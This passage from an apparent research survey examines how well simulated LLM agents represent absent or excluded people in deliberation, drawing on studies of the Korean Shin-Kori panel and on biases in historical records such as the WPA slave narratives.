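Here pᵢ is the percentage the persona wanted for priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. If the persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 of these debates, agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four other models. None of these factors depends on the merits of a persona's case. A living person can choose the instructions for the agent that represents them, but the organiser chooses them for an invented stakeholder. A researcher simulating 1787 could therefore weaken an enslaved delegate by setting a lower word limit.

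Anthis and colleagues also ran a study in which 746 people tried three ways of contributing to a budget for AI safety. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they debated with four simulated personas themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and debated on their behalf, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy. People changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after debating with the personas and 13.9 points after the agents' debates, so much of the change may come from thinking about the subject. The researchers did not intend the personas as accurate forecasts of human behaviour, but people still revised their views after debating with them. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

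### People who could be asked

If an agent starts by interviewing someone, that person can correct it. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where agents deliberate for absent users, who can inspect and correct the output at any time. Nobody can correct Tony in this way because he doesn't exist, but real business owners could say whether he represents their views.

Researchers could easily check the tool's list by asking 50 business owners near the campus for their concerns before showing them anything, then comparing the two lists. If the tool produced eight points and the owners raised 24, with six in common, three-quarters of the tool's points would be genuine, but it would have found only a quarter of the owners' concerns. Researchers could not have calculated either figure from the delegates' ratings.

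Once the researchers have interviewed 50 owners, though, the assembly could read the interviews or invite some of the owners. A simulation saves effort only if nobody does the interviews, and it is most tempting where people are hardest to interview. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, presents "Ask Amina", a simulated Sudanese refugee in a camp in Chad that draws on material collected by other AI agents. It told a reporter from 404 Media, "It's tough here in the camp, but we're staying strong." A workshop at the United Nations University presented quick surveys in dangerous places and simulated community dialogues as uses for such agents. The university's Center for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) says it is not proposing them as ready solutions and wants safeguards against harm to the people they portray. *Algorithms in the room* criticises the broader hope that AI can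 bring under-represented groups' views to powerful decision-makers.

The Empty Chair tool would run on the Philadelphia Convention with little modification. Madison's notes could serve as the transcript, and a model would readily generate three people missing from the debate and their objections. Readers could then turn to these simulated objections instead of the petitions that enslaved people wrote, though the simulation could not replace a conversation with them, since none is possible.

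Modern readers would also have less evidence for judging the results than the students had. One delegate wanted to hear from the business owner because he seemed to represent "people like my mom". That delegate could have asked their mother whether the tool's portrayal was accurate.

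## Simulated deliberation compared with a real one

A simulated discussion is easier to judge when real people have discussed the same question. In 2017 a panel of 471 South Korean citizens deliberated on whether their government should finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and the organisers surveyed them at several stages. Jang, Min and colleagues used this panel in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* to test whether simulated citizens change their minds as real ones do.

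Jang and colleagues set two conditions for a simulated public. Its members must start with the opinions of the population they represent, and what they hear from one another must affect their final opinions. The researchers tested both conditions on other policy questions before turning to the reactors. They ran most of these tests on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol and repeated many on GPT-6-luna, DeepSeek-V4.1, Claude-Haiku-5.5, Qwen-3.8-flash and the older GPT-4.1-mini. All six models answered without reasoning first, so models that do reason might perform differently.

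### Starting opinions

The researchers had GPT-6-sol play 640 fictional Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The personas answered eight policy questions from two national surveys by choosing between two positions. One question was whether help for working parents should start with flexible hours or with higher parental-leave pay. Nearly all the personas chose flexible hours, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents. Across all eight questions and every demographic group, the average gap between personas and real respondents was 29 percentage points.

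The personas also often got the direction of differences between groups wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women, to see which group favoured a position more. The personas matched the real direction in 49 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in ten. They did no better when the real groups were more than five points apart, matching the direction in 14 of 39 comparisons and reversing it in 19.

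Personas with the same sex, age group, education and region answered far more alike than real people who shared those traits. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two such personas picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

The average gap by question was 41 points without any persona, 30 with the four demographic facts and 31 with the life story added, so the stories did not narrow the gap. Real interviews helped much more in Park and colleagues' study, probably because they contain information about an actual person. The other five models had gaps of at least 23 points, and none matched the direction of group differences in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons.

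### Debates with nobody to debate

In the second condition, six agents debated a question, three on each side. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole discussion so far and spoke once. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers asked each agent which position it preferred and kept the answers out of the discussion.

Between 35 and 50 per cent of agents changed sides. On six of the seven questions that could be tested this way, the agents went from an even split to a clear majority. A reader of the transcripts would probably conclude that one side had won the argument.

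The researchers then ran the same agents in a sealed monologue, in which each agent speaks three times but sees only its own earlier statements. If the agents had persuaded one another in the debates, the rooms should have stayed closer to an even split in the monologues. This table shows how many of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured the first position at the end, on average:

| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue |
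|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Tougher penalties or voluntary action | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change or changing energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

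Agents reached most of the majorities without hearing anyone else, and in five of the six models the average difference between debates and monologues was within half an agent. The discussion did have some effect, since in individual rooms GPT-6-sol's debates differed from the monologues by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. This effect was largest on penalties, the only question that had divided the personas in the survey.

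The starting positions also often mattered little. On six of seven questions, rooms ended close to the same place whether everyone started on one side or the other. When six GPT-6-luna agents all began by preferring a better curriculum, all six ended up preferring more childcare.

When Jang and colleagues added a single line to the prompt restating an agent's position before it first spoke, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from about half to almost none. In the other models it fell to between 1 and 27 per cent. In one version of the test, agents argued for an assigned side in an opening statement, and none later left it. Hiding another agent's statements made no difference, but when an agent's own statements were hidden from it, the share changing sides rose back to 47 per cent. An agent's own text therefore seems to matter more than other agents' arguments. The researchers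 could not tell whether the agents were trying to stay consistent, had persuaded themselves or had treated the restated position as an instruction.

### Good discussion without persuasion

Political scientists often judge a deliberation by the quality of what people say. The Discourse Quality Index, a standard scheme, rates each contribution on criteria such as how well it justifies a position, whether it appeals to the common good and how much respect it shows. Jang and colleagues added reciprocity, which measures whether a speaker responds to someone else's point. Two models from other companies rated GPT-6-sol's debates as respectful, and their reciprocity scores for the debates rose from 0.70 out of 1 in the first round to 0.94 in the third.

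The sealed monologues scored slightly higher than the debates on justification, common good and respect. Rooms where restated positions kept everyone from changing sides also scored higher than rooms where agents moved freely, both on respect (1.95 against 1.25, out of 2) and on reciprocity (0.96 against 0.85). These scores measure how a contribution is written, so "I understand the concern about cost, but safety comes first" scores for respect and reciprocity whether or not the speaker has reconsidered anything. The justification score has a further weakness, because two human annotators agreed on it only slightly more often than chance would predict.

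Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports a similar result from 1,320 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' discourse scored 2.94 out of 4, close to the 2.98 of a European deliberative poll. But Flechtner also used a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank the policy options, and for every pair of participants the index compares two correlations:

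DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r(reasons) − r(policies)|

Here r(reasons) measures how closely the pair's ratings of the statements agree, and r(policies) measures how closely their policy rankings agree. If two people have correlations of 0.8 on reasons and 0.3 on policies, their score is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Two people who disagree about everything can still score 1 if they disagree equally about reasons and policies.

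Real assemblies raised this index by about 0.10. The agents raised it by 0.03 when given detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Their gains were mostly on practical questions such as where to build a bridge, and the index fell on ethical disputes such as begging policy. The agents' initial opinions also differed only about a third as much as the humans' did, so they had little disagreement to work through.

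In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner tried to fix this by building personas from groups of real survey answers. The agents then started further apart than people do, but the index did not improve. The pilot was small, but it suggests that adding diverse participants isn't enough to make a model deliberate.

### The Shin-Kori panel

The real panel had far more information and discussion to draw on than a simulated one. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) reports that organisers interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and invited 500 to take part. Participants heard competing experts, questioned them and talked in small groups. According to Participedia, an online collection of participation cases, they also received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter from each side, and the final session lasted three days. The panel recommended finishing the reactors, by 59.5 to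 40.5 per cent (Jung, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, 2017).

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real answers to the organisers' first survey, matched to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, leaving out anyone undecided:

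| | At the start | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

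Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the six models, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5's was statistically indistinguishable from the panel's. Information slightly raised the panel's support but lowered the agents' support in five of the six models. After the debate, as after the monologues, a majority of agents in every model favoured halting construction, the opposite of the panel's decision.

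The panel's steady percentages leave out undecided members, who fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel at the start to 3.3 per cent at the end. Support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel. The panel mostly helped undecided members choose, and they split between the two sides in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. Some of the simulated agents had already chosen a side at the start. When the researchers offered an undecided option, only 11 per cent of GPT-6-sol's agents initially took it, compared with 67 per cent of GPT-6-luna's.

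A choice between two options also does not capture all of the panel's judgment. *South Koreans recommend gov't complete 2 nuclear reactors* (Associated Press, 2017) reports that a little over half of the panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power even after finishing the reactors. A simulation that predicted the vote correctly could still miss this combination of views.

The agents were better at identifying which of two real groups supported the reactors more. When the groups differed by more than five points, the models were right in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Including party affiliation, which the earlier personas lacked, may have helped. But the models' estimates of support within individual groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

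The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the agents had only two short summaries and three rounds of talk, while the panel had a sourcebook, experts and three days of moderated discussion. This could explain why the agents changed differently after the start, but not why they started so far from the panel.

### Who made the argument

Jang and colleagues also tested whether agents consider other participants' arguments fairly. They showed each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label naming the speaker. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93 per cent switched sides when the argument was labelled as coming from their own last turn, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was labelled as an expert's and 18 per cent when labelled as another participant's. In all six models, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as another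 participant's than when it had no label.

The test shows that an agent's response depends heavily on something other than the content of the argument. It has no human results for comparison, though, and people may discount one another's arguments too. In a simulated convention, an enslaved participant's objection would carry a speaker's name, and that label alone might make it less persuasive to the delegates.

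All six models also gave the real poll's outcome correctly when asked directly, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional plant called Garam. No model came more than two points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for construction fell from 45.0 to 18.7 per cent. Knowledge of the outcome therefore does not explain the mismatch and may have reduced it in some models. However, the disguise was incomplete because the summaries still mentioned a real earthquake and the real costs.

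### Drifting towards the model's own stance

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for agents that change their minds without being persuaded. They had models play Republicans and Democrats debating climate change, racism, gun violence and illegal immigration. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", and the researchers treated its opinions as the model's own.

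During the debate, the partisan agents' views moved towards those of the third agent, whose views did not change. The partisans' views shifted in the same direction when the researchers removed the third agent. Even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme.

To test whether the model's stance caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican, then reran the debates with the same personas. All the agents, including the Democrats, shifted in the Republican direction. This is good evidence that the underlying model influences where a debate ends, regardless of the personas.

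Later work suggests that agents do not always move towards one position. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found no single pattern in newer models. Some agents assigned as opponents became supporters, while agents running on Grok, xAI's model, kept an extreme position throughout. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated chatbots that took the other side, and the chatbots moved towards the people far more than the people moved towards them. A model's position may therefore shift towards that of a determined opponent as well as drift on its own.

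The model's own stance can also be hard to identify. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol's answers almost always favoured changing energy sources over adapting to climate change. With Korean personas, they almost always favoured adaptation, and its debates ended there too. A researcher who tested for bias by questioning the model without a persona would have expected the opposite outcome. Debates seem to drift towards the position a model produces for the given characters and instructions, which may differ from the one it gives without a persona.

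### Other comparisons with real discussions

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used another real deliberation, America in One Room, which brought together 526 American voters in 2019. They built a persona for each voter, ran the personas on five models, and measured how their answers changed after they received balanced briefing material. The real participants became slightly less critical of the other party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Personas on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B also became less critical, but by five to seven times as much. Personas on DeepSeek V3 barely changed, and those on GPT-5.1 became more critical by 0.50 points.

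The researchers also replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points among personas on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in people who had attended the real event. A change of opinion after reading is therefore weak evidence that a persona responded to what it read. Letting the personas discuss the briefing made those on GPT-5.1 more realistic but increased the change in those on Gemini from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

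Fine-tuning on real discussions has produced more encouraging results. For Chuang, Tu and colleagues' *DEBATE* (2025), 2,788 Americans discussed 107 controversial topics in groups of four. Each person chatted with the other three in turn and privately rated their opinion before and after. The researchers measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation of a group's opinions, so a more negative number means more convergence. The change in private ratings was −0.10 for the human groups and −0.34 for simulations of them using Llama 3.1 8B. After the model was fine-tuned on transcripts from other groups, the change for the simulated groups was −0.06. The improvement also held for new topics and for two other models.

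In one example, a real participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout. The original model had the simulated participant announce "a change of heart" and move from strong disagreement to strong agreement, whereas the fine-tuned model had the participant continue to distrust the news. Chuang and colleagues still found errors in how simulated individuals changed their minds. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) reports that it is feasible to fine-tune models to represent particular people in a search for consensus.

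Chuang and colleagues found that untuned agents respond too strongly to their partners, which seems to conflict with the weak effect of other agents in the Korean study. The two studies used different models and instructions, but drift could also explain part of the conflict. An agent with an extreme opinion usually has a partner closer to the middle, so if it drifts towards the middle on its own, it will appear to be following its partner. Sealed monologues, in which the same agents have no partner, would show how much of the shift the partner causes. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a statistical model to estimate how much interaction, bias and noise each contribute to a shift.

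### A verdict with no panel to check it

With each of six models, simulated debates between agents built from real citizens' records favored halting construction in South Korea, but the real panel decided otherwise. Without that panel, there would have been little reason to doubt the simulations. No real panel exists to check a simulated debate on the three-fifths rule that includes the people who were excluded. If simulations with all six models came out against the rule, the agreement would look like strong evidence of what a fair convention would have decided, but it could still be wrong.

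The instructions could also determine the result. If the organisers restate each delegate's position at the start, the slaveholders will probably keep theirs to the end, and the vote will depend on which delegates the organisers included. If they don't, about half the delegates may change sides even if nobody argues with them.

Researchers can still run some of the tests for 1787, because those tests need no human data. They could repeat the debate as sealed monologues, in which no delegate hears another, start it with different majorities, and remove the speakers' names. If the convention rejects the rule just as often in the monologues, the excluded participants' arguments did not cause the result. These tests can expose a bad simulation, but a model might pass them all and still start with the wrong opinions. In the Korean case, only the survey revealed that problem.

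Fine-tuning would be difficult too, because it depends on records of how people argued and changed their minds. Madison's notes could supply some for the delegates, but no comparable records exist for most of the people they excluded. A model trained on the notes might make an enslaved participant argue like a delegate.

### The case for surfacing arguments

Jang and colleagues hope that simulated debates can surface arguments because their agents gave a variety of reasons. The agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first statements and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. Rooms where nobody changed sides produced about as many reasons, so the number of reasons does not seem to depend on realistic changes of opinion.

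They want to let readers explore these arguments without reading every transcript. A visual display could summarise each agent's positions and reasons, trace how they develop, and compare debates held under different conditions. A historian could use it to see which objections to the three-fifths rule appear only when the simulation includes enslaved participants.

The Korean surveys, however, record opinions and not arguments, so Jang and colleagues could not check whether their agents raised the points that Koreans raise. The Shin-Kori sourcebook would allow a partial check, since each side wrote a chapter making its case. Researchers could have agents debate the reactors without any summaries and count how many of the sourcebook's arguments the agents raise, though the models may have seen the book in training. Researchers could also leave out the final vote, which isn't needed to list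 arguments and is the part of the simulation most likely to mislead.

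## Whether a biased record can correct itself

No survey or panel can check a simulated debate of 1787, so its value depends on what surviving texts reveal about the people the Convention excluded. Underwood and colleagues call the written record "a biased sample of past behavior". An argument from information theory implies that no model trained on that record can supply what the record lacks. Historians have a reply that works for some questions but not others.

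### The information argument

A model learns about an excluded group's views only through text. The views shaped some documents, a few of those survived, and the model's output depends on the ones it received:

V → T → M

V stands for the group's views, T for all the text that goes into the model, including the prompt, and M for the output. A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to every chain of this kind:

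I(V; M) ≤ I(V; T)

The mutual information I(V; T) is the average amount by which reading the input text T reduces uncertainty about the group's views V. The inequality means that the output can contain no more information about those views than the input text does.

The proof is short. The information that T and M together hold about V can be divided in two ways:

I(V; T) + I(V; M | T) = I(V; M) + I(V; T | M)

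The bar means "for someone who already has". Someone who already has the text learns nothing more about V from the output, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, because on average new information never increases uncertainty. So I(V; M) cannot exceed I(V; T).

Suppose an enslaved woman was as likely to approve of a rule as to disapprove. Her opinion then has one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss. If a document has a 75 per cent chance of reporting her opinion correctly, reading it removes 0.19 bits of that uncertainty. A model whose only evidence is this document cannot remove more, or guess her opinion correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. If the document is unrelated to her opinion, the model's answer will be too, even if it is well written.

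A larger model doesn't raise this limit, and a better prompt raises it only if the prompt contains new evidence, which then becomes part of T. The same limit applies to historians, who also know the dead only through surviving evidence. Under the inequality, a model can still find things in T that nobody has noticed, and a researcher can still correct a biased record with outside knowledge, such as population figures.

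### Giving rare voices more weight

In an invented country, elites make up 40 per cent of the population and excluded people 60 per cent. A norm has the approval of 80 per cent of the elites and 20 per cent of the excluded. Overall approval is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%

so a fair vote would reject the norm. Now suppose that 1,000 opinions survive, 950 of them from elites. They include 760 approvals from elites and ten from excluded people, so approval appears to be 77 per cent. A model that mirrors these texts would report a large majority for a norm that most people opposed.

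A researcher who knows the population figures can correct this by reweighting. Excluded people supply 5 per cent of the opinions but make up 60 per cent of the population, so each of their opinions should count 12 times. Each elite opinion should count 40/95 times, or about 0.42. The estimate is then 44 per cent, which is the true figure. A researcher using a silicon sample does the same thing by choosing the profiles.

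Reweighting works only if the 50 surviving opinions from excluded people are typical of the group. Disapproval may have been dangerous, so people may have recorded it only a quarter as often as approval. In that case, if every approval was recorded, 100 excluded people, 80 of whom disapproved, would leave records of 20 approvals and 20 disapprovals. The group would appear evenly split, and reweighting would put overall approval at 62 per cent, so the norm would now pass.

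A researcher who knew how selective the record was could correct for that too:

true odds of approval = r × apparent odds

Here r is how often disapproval entered the record relative to approval. With apparent odds of 1 to 1 and r = ¼, the true odds of approval are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. If r were one-tenth, the group's approval would be 9 per cent and overall approval 37 per cent. We cannot tell from the surviving opinions which value is right, because an even split could come from a divided group or from a hostile one that kept quiet.

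If there is no usable evidence about the excluded group, its approval could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Overall approval is then between 32 and 92 per cent, if the figure for elites is right.

| What the researcher has | Excluded group's approval | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 20% | 44% |
| The record at face value | – | 77% |
| A reweighted record with typical survivors | 20% | 44% |
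| A reweighted record with disapproval recorded a quarter as often | 50% | 62% |
| No usable evidence on the group | 0–100% | 32–92% |

A model asked for a figure in the last case will probably still give one, and a reader may mistake it for a finding. Reporting the range is more honest and shows what evidence would settle the question. To conclude that most people opposed the norm, a historian only needs to show that fewer than 30 per cent of the excluded group approved. Evidence too rough to measure the group's approval might still show that.

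### Evidence from flight, lawsuits and laws

Much of the evidence that could correct a biased record comes from what excluded people did. When enslaved people ran away, joined revolts or sued for freedom, other people recorded it. A slaveholder who advertised for a runaway had no reason to invent the escape, so his advertisement is better evidence of what enslaved people wanted than a letter in which he calls them contented.

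In her American Historical Association address, Glymph extends this reasoning to laws, some of which she reads as "outbursts" against what enslaved people were doing. A Virginia law of 1662 begins by noting that "some doubts have arisen" about whether the children of Englishmen and Black women were free, then declares that children take their mother's status. Glymph interprets this as an attempt to stop enslaved women's children from claiming freedom. She also cites William and Mary Butler, who in 1770 accused a Maryland man of illegally enslaving them, and Ruth Middleton, who embroidered the story of her enslaved ancestors on a cotton sack. Glymph rejects the idea that the archive is a black hole from which no enslaved person's voice can escape.

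Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) describe how the historian Marjoleine Kars used 900 court testimonies from enslaved people whom Dutch officials interrogated after the defeat of a revolt that began in 1763 in Berbice, South America. The witnesses spoke under pressure, and admitting support for the rebels could be dangerous, but Kars argues that their accounts still contain information about their experiences.

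All of these sources add to T, so they raise the limit, but the inequality still holds. How far they raise it depends on the question. Flight is strong evidence that a person wanted to leave but weak evidence of their views on seats in Congress. Flight also depended on opportunity. An 1851 list of runaways includes a woman named Patience with her five children, but many other parents must have wanted to leave and judged it impossible. A count of runaways would therefore understate how many people rejected slavery, and a model trained on the advertisements would learn mostly about those who fled.

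### The Federal Writers' Project interviews

The largest body of direct testimony about American slavery is a selective record. Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project interviewed less than 2 per cent of the formerly enslaved people still alive, according to the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*. The project did not draw a representative sample. Most Black people over 85 lived in the countryside, but most interviewees lived in cities, probably because the writers did too. Kansas contributed three interviews and Arkansas nearly 700. More than 70 years had passed since Emancipation, and most interviewees had known slavery only as children or adolescents.

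The project's Black unit in Florida, which included the novelist Zora Neale Hurston, interviewed former slaves in 1936, and the results led officials in Washington to start a regional programme the next year. According to the Library of Congress's *The WPA and the Slave Narrative Collection*, the interviewers were almost exclusively white once Washington took charge. Reviewers in Georgia had earlier reported that Black interviewers seemed "able to gain better insight", but the national office made no special effort to use them.

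Some of the white interviewers came from families that had owned slaves. The people they questioned were old, mostly very poor and living under segregation, and some hoped the interviewer could help them get government support. They had good reasons not to complain about white people.

Black writers conducted some of the interviews, so researchers can compare these with the ones white writers conducted. The historian Paul Escott classified the answers by hand for a 1979 book. Kambhampati (2018) counted words in 1,463 interviews, 1,177 by white writers and 286 by Black writers, for a Yale undergraduate thesis titled *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*.

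| Measure | White interviewer | Black interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their food as good (Escott) | 72% | 46% |
| Expressed unfavourable attitudes to former masters (Escott) | 26% | 39% |
| Words for whipping per interview, all states (Kambhampati) | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| Words for whipping per interview, Arkansas (Kambhampati) | 0.29 | 2.46 |
| References to the Ku Klux Klan per interview, all states (Kambhampati) | 0.37 | 0.72 |

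The interviewer's race may not explain all of these differences. In Kambhampati's sample, Black writers conducted 46 of Florida's 50 interviews and none of North Carolina's 177, so some of the gap could reflect differences between states. He therefore analysed Arkansas separately and found a wider gap in references to whipping there. Interviews by Black writers were also 38 per cent longer, but that is too little to explain nearly three times as many references. Interviewers' individual habits are harder to rule out. One Arkansas writer conducted 286 interviews, and a few busy interviewers could change the averages a great deal if they always or never asked about whipping.

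The comparison gives a rough estimate of r, which the invented country lacked. The odds of an unfavourable attitude towards a master were 26 to 74 (0.35) with white interviewers and 39 to 61 (0.64) with Black interviewers. Relative to other answers, criticism was about 0.55 times as common in front of a white interviewer. For food, the odds of a good rating were three times as high with a white interviewer as with a Black one. In a study of family relationships cited by the Library of Congress, Herman Lantz found no evidence that the interviewer's race affected what people reported.

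No single correction works for the whole collection. A researcher can use the interviews with some confidence to study families, but has to adjust them to study opinions about masters. This adjustment only accounts for what white interviewers missed compared with Black ones. Black interviewers also worked for the government, in places where criticising white people could be dangerous, so the 39 per cent figure may be too low as well.

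Without such an adjustment, the interviews can mislead badly. In 1998 the North Carolina branch of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, challenged a community college course taught by members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. The instructors had used these interviews to claim that "70 percent of slaves were satisfied with their lives in captivity".

### One woman, two interviews

Susan Hamlin of Charleston gave the project two interviews, one to a white writer and one to a Black writer. Both writers worked from the same set of questions, and History Matters publishes the interviews together.

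Jessie Butler, the white interviewer, let Hamlin believe she came from the welfare office. In History Matters' *Interview with Ex-Slave*, Hamlin calls her owner, Edward Fuller, a good man whom everyone loved. He hired her out to look after children and kept the seven dollars a month she earned. Butler asks whether that wasn't fair, and Hamlin agrees that it was. When Butler asks whether Black people would have been better off in Africa, Hamlin answers that God put them under white people to be taught.

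In the other interview, History Matters' *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, Hamlin describes a laundress named Clory, whom Fuller's household whipped so badly that Hamlin expected her to die. Women gave birth at eight in the morning and were back at work by noon. The day after his owner whipped him, Hamlin's father tied the man to a tree, whipped him just as hard and escaped to the North.

The two accounts agree on many facts, including the house on St Philip Street, the wartime move to Aiken and Fuller's reluctance to sell his slaves. They differ mostly in what Hamlin says about violence and what she thinks of white people. She tells even Butler that owners sold babies while their mothers screamed.

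A model trained on both transcripts without information about who asked the questions might produce a speaker halfway between the two, who says slavery was harsh but her owner was kind. That speaker would represent neither interview well. The difference between the interviews is evidence of what a Black woman in 1930s Charleston could safely say, but readers can use it only if they know who the interviewers were. Kambhampati left out about 900 interviews because he could not establish the interviewer's identity or race.

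Writing up the interviews also distorted the record. Lauren Tilton explains in *Race and Place* that interviewers worked from memory and notes, and that state and national editors then revised the text. John Lomax, the project's folklore editor, devised a standard "negro dialect" with spellings such as "de" and "dat", which erased regional differences. Tilton found that white interviewers used it significantly more than Black ones did.

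If heavy dialect appears mostly in the interviews where people were most guarded, a language model asked to sound like a formerly enslaved person may also produce the guarded opinions found in those interviews. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to test by giving a model the same question in dialect and in standard English.

The usual way to detect such errors is to compare a simulation with reliable data. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that for marginalised groups this data may itself be a product of discrimination. They want developers to check simulations against what communities report about their own experience. In the 1930s, someone could have made a similar check on Hamlin's interview by sending a different interviewer.

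### Giving the past our own opinions

A developer could try to offset a record written by slaveholders by using a model tuned on modern values. This risks the opposite error of giving people of the past the opinions we wish they had held. Careful prompting may not prevent it. *Time Machine Experiments* cites evidence that telling a current model to forget later events does not reliably work, especially when those events are only indirectly related to the question.

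If such a model put approval of the norm in the invented country at 10 per cent among elites and zero among the excluded, overall approval would be 4 per cent. A historian could reject this immediately, because the elites' surviving opinions show that overall approval must be at least 32 per cent. But if the model imitated the elites correctly and still put approval among the excluded at zero, the result would be exactly 32 per cent. That fits all the evidence, so the error is hardest to detect in the group that the simulation was meant to restore.

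It is also the error that readers are least likely to question, because a simulated enslaved delegate who condemns slavery in modern terms seems right, and most real enslaved people surely did want to be free. But the simulation leaves out the 20 per cent of excluded people who approved of the norm, and their reasons for approving. Some may have feared the alternative, and others may have believed what ministers and masters told them. Hamlin may have believed some of what she told Butler about God. A model that gave only her angrier interview would appeal more to modern readers, but it would rule out that possibility without evidence.

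Old computational tools can produce similar errors. Kambhampati tried to measure how positively people spoke of their masters with a standard dictionary that gives words emotional scores. The dictionary rated "master" as strongly positive, as in mastering a subject, and "free" as negative. He removed "master" from the calculation but still found no significant difference between the two sets of interviews.

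Grief-Albert and colleagues prefer base models for simulating opinions in free text and advise checking the results against real population data. When simulating people from the past, a base model trained on the record is likely to err towards the 77 per cent, while a heavily tuned one may err towards modern opinion. An intermediate amount of tuning might produce 44 per cent, but researchers could identify that amount only if they already knew the answer.

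### Recovering more evidence

Researchers can avoid this problem by using models to find evidence that people have overlooked. Luthra and colleagues worked on about 10,000 wills from the Dutch East India Company, which ran a trading empire in Asia. The wills fill 53,370 pages and date mainly from the eighteenth century. Dutch archivists indexed them in the nineteenth century but listed only the European men who made them. The index omitted the wives who made wills jointly with their husbands, and all the local and enslaved people the wills mention as heirs, housemates, concubines, creditors, debtors or property.

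The data-processing inequality also applies to an index, which can hold no more information than the documents behind it. This index left out almost everything the wills recorded about people without power. Anyone who searched the wills through it would have found an archive of European men, even though the wills also contained these other people's names.

Luthra and colleagues propose recovering them in three steps:

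1. Software converts scans of the handwritten pages to text.
2. People mark a sample of the text, labelling every mention of a person, place or organisation, including people whom the will describes but does not name. The team published 68,429 of these labels.
3. A neural network learns from the labels and marks the remaining pages, which gives researchers a much fuller index.

In one of the wills, Thiberius Domingo, a Company employee who was ill in bed, frees two enslaved people on condition that they convert to the Reformed Church. They are Poedak of Mangerijen and Bermoela of Bali, and neither name would appear in the old index.

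This method also makes mistakes. In the best result from an earlier test on Dutch notarial records, which Luthra and colleagues cite, about 76 per cent of the names were found, and about 27 per cent of the names marked were wrong. But a historian can check each marked name against the page, whereas there is no record to check if a model invents an opinion for Bermoela.

Roles and relationships are easier to recover than opinions, as in the hidden-event experiments described earlier. Domingo's will shows that Poedak and Bermoela existed, where people said they came from and the terms on which they would be freed, but not what they thought of those terms. For someone like William, the enslaved son in Lucy Buchanan's will, there may be no more evidence to recover.

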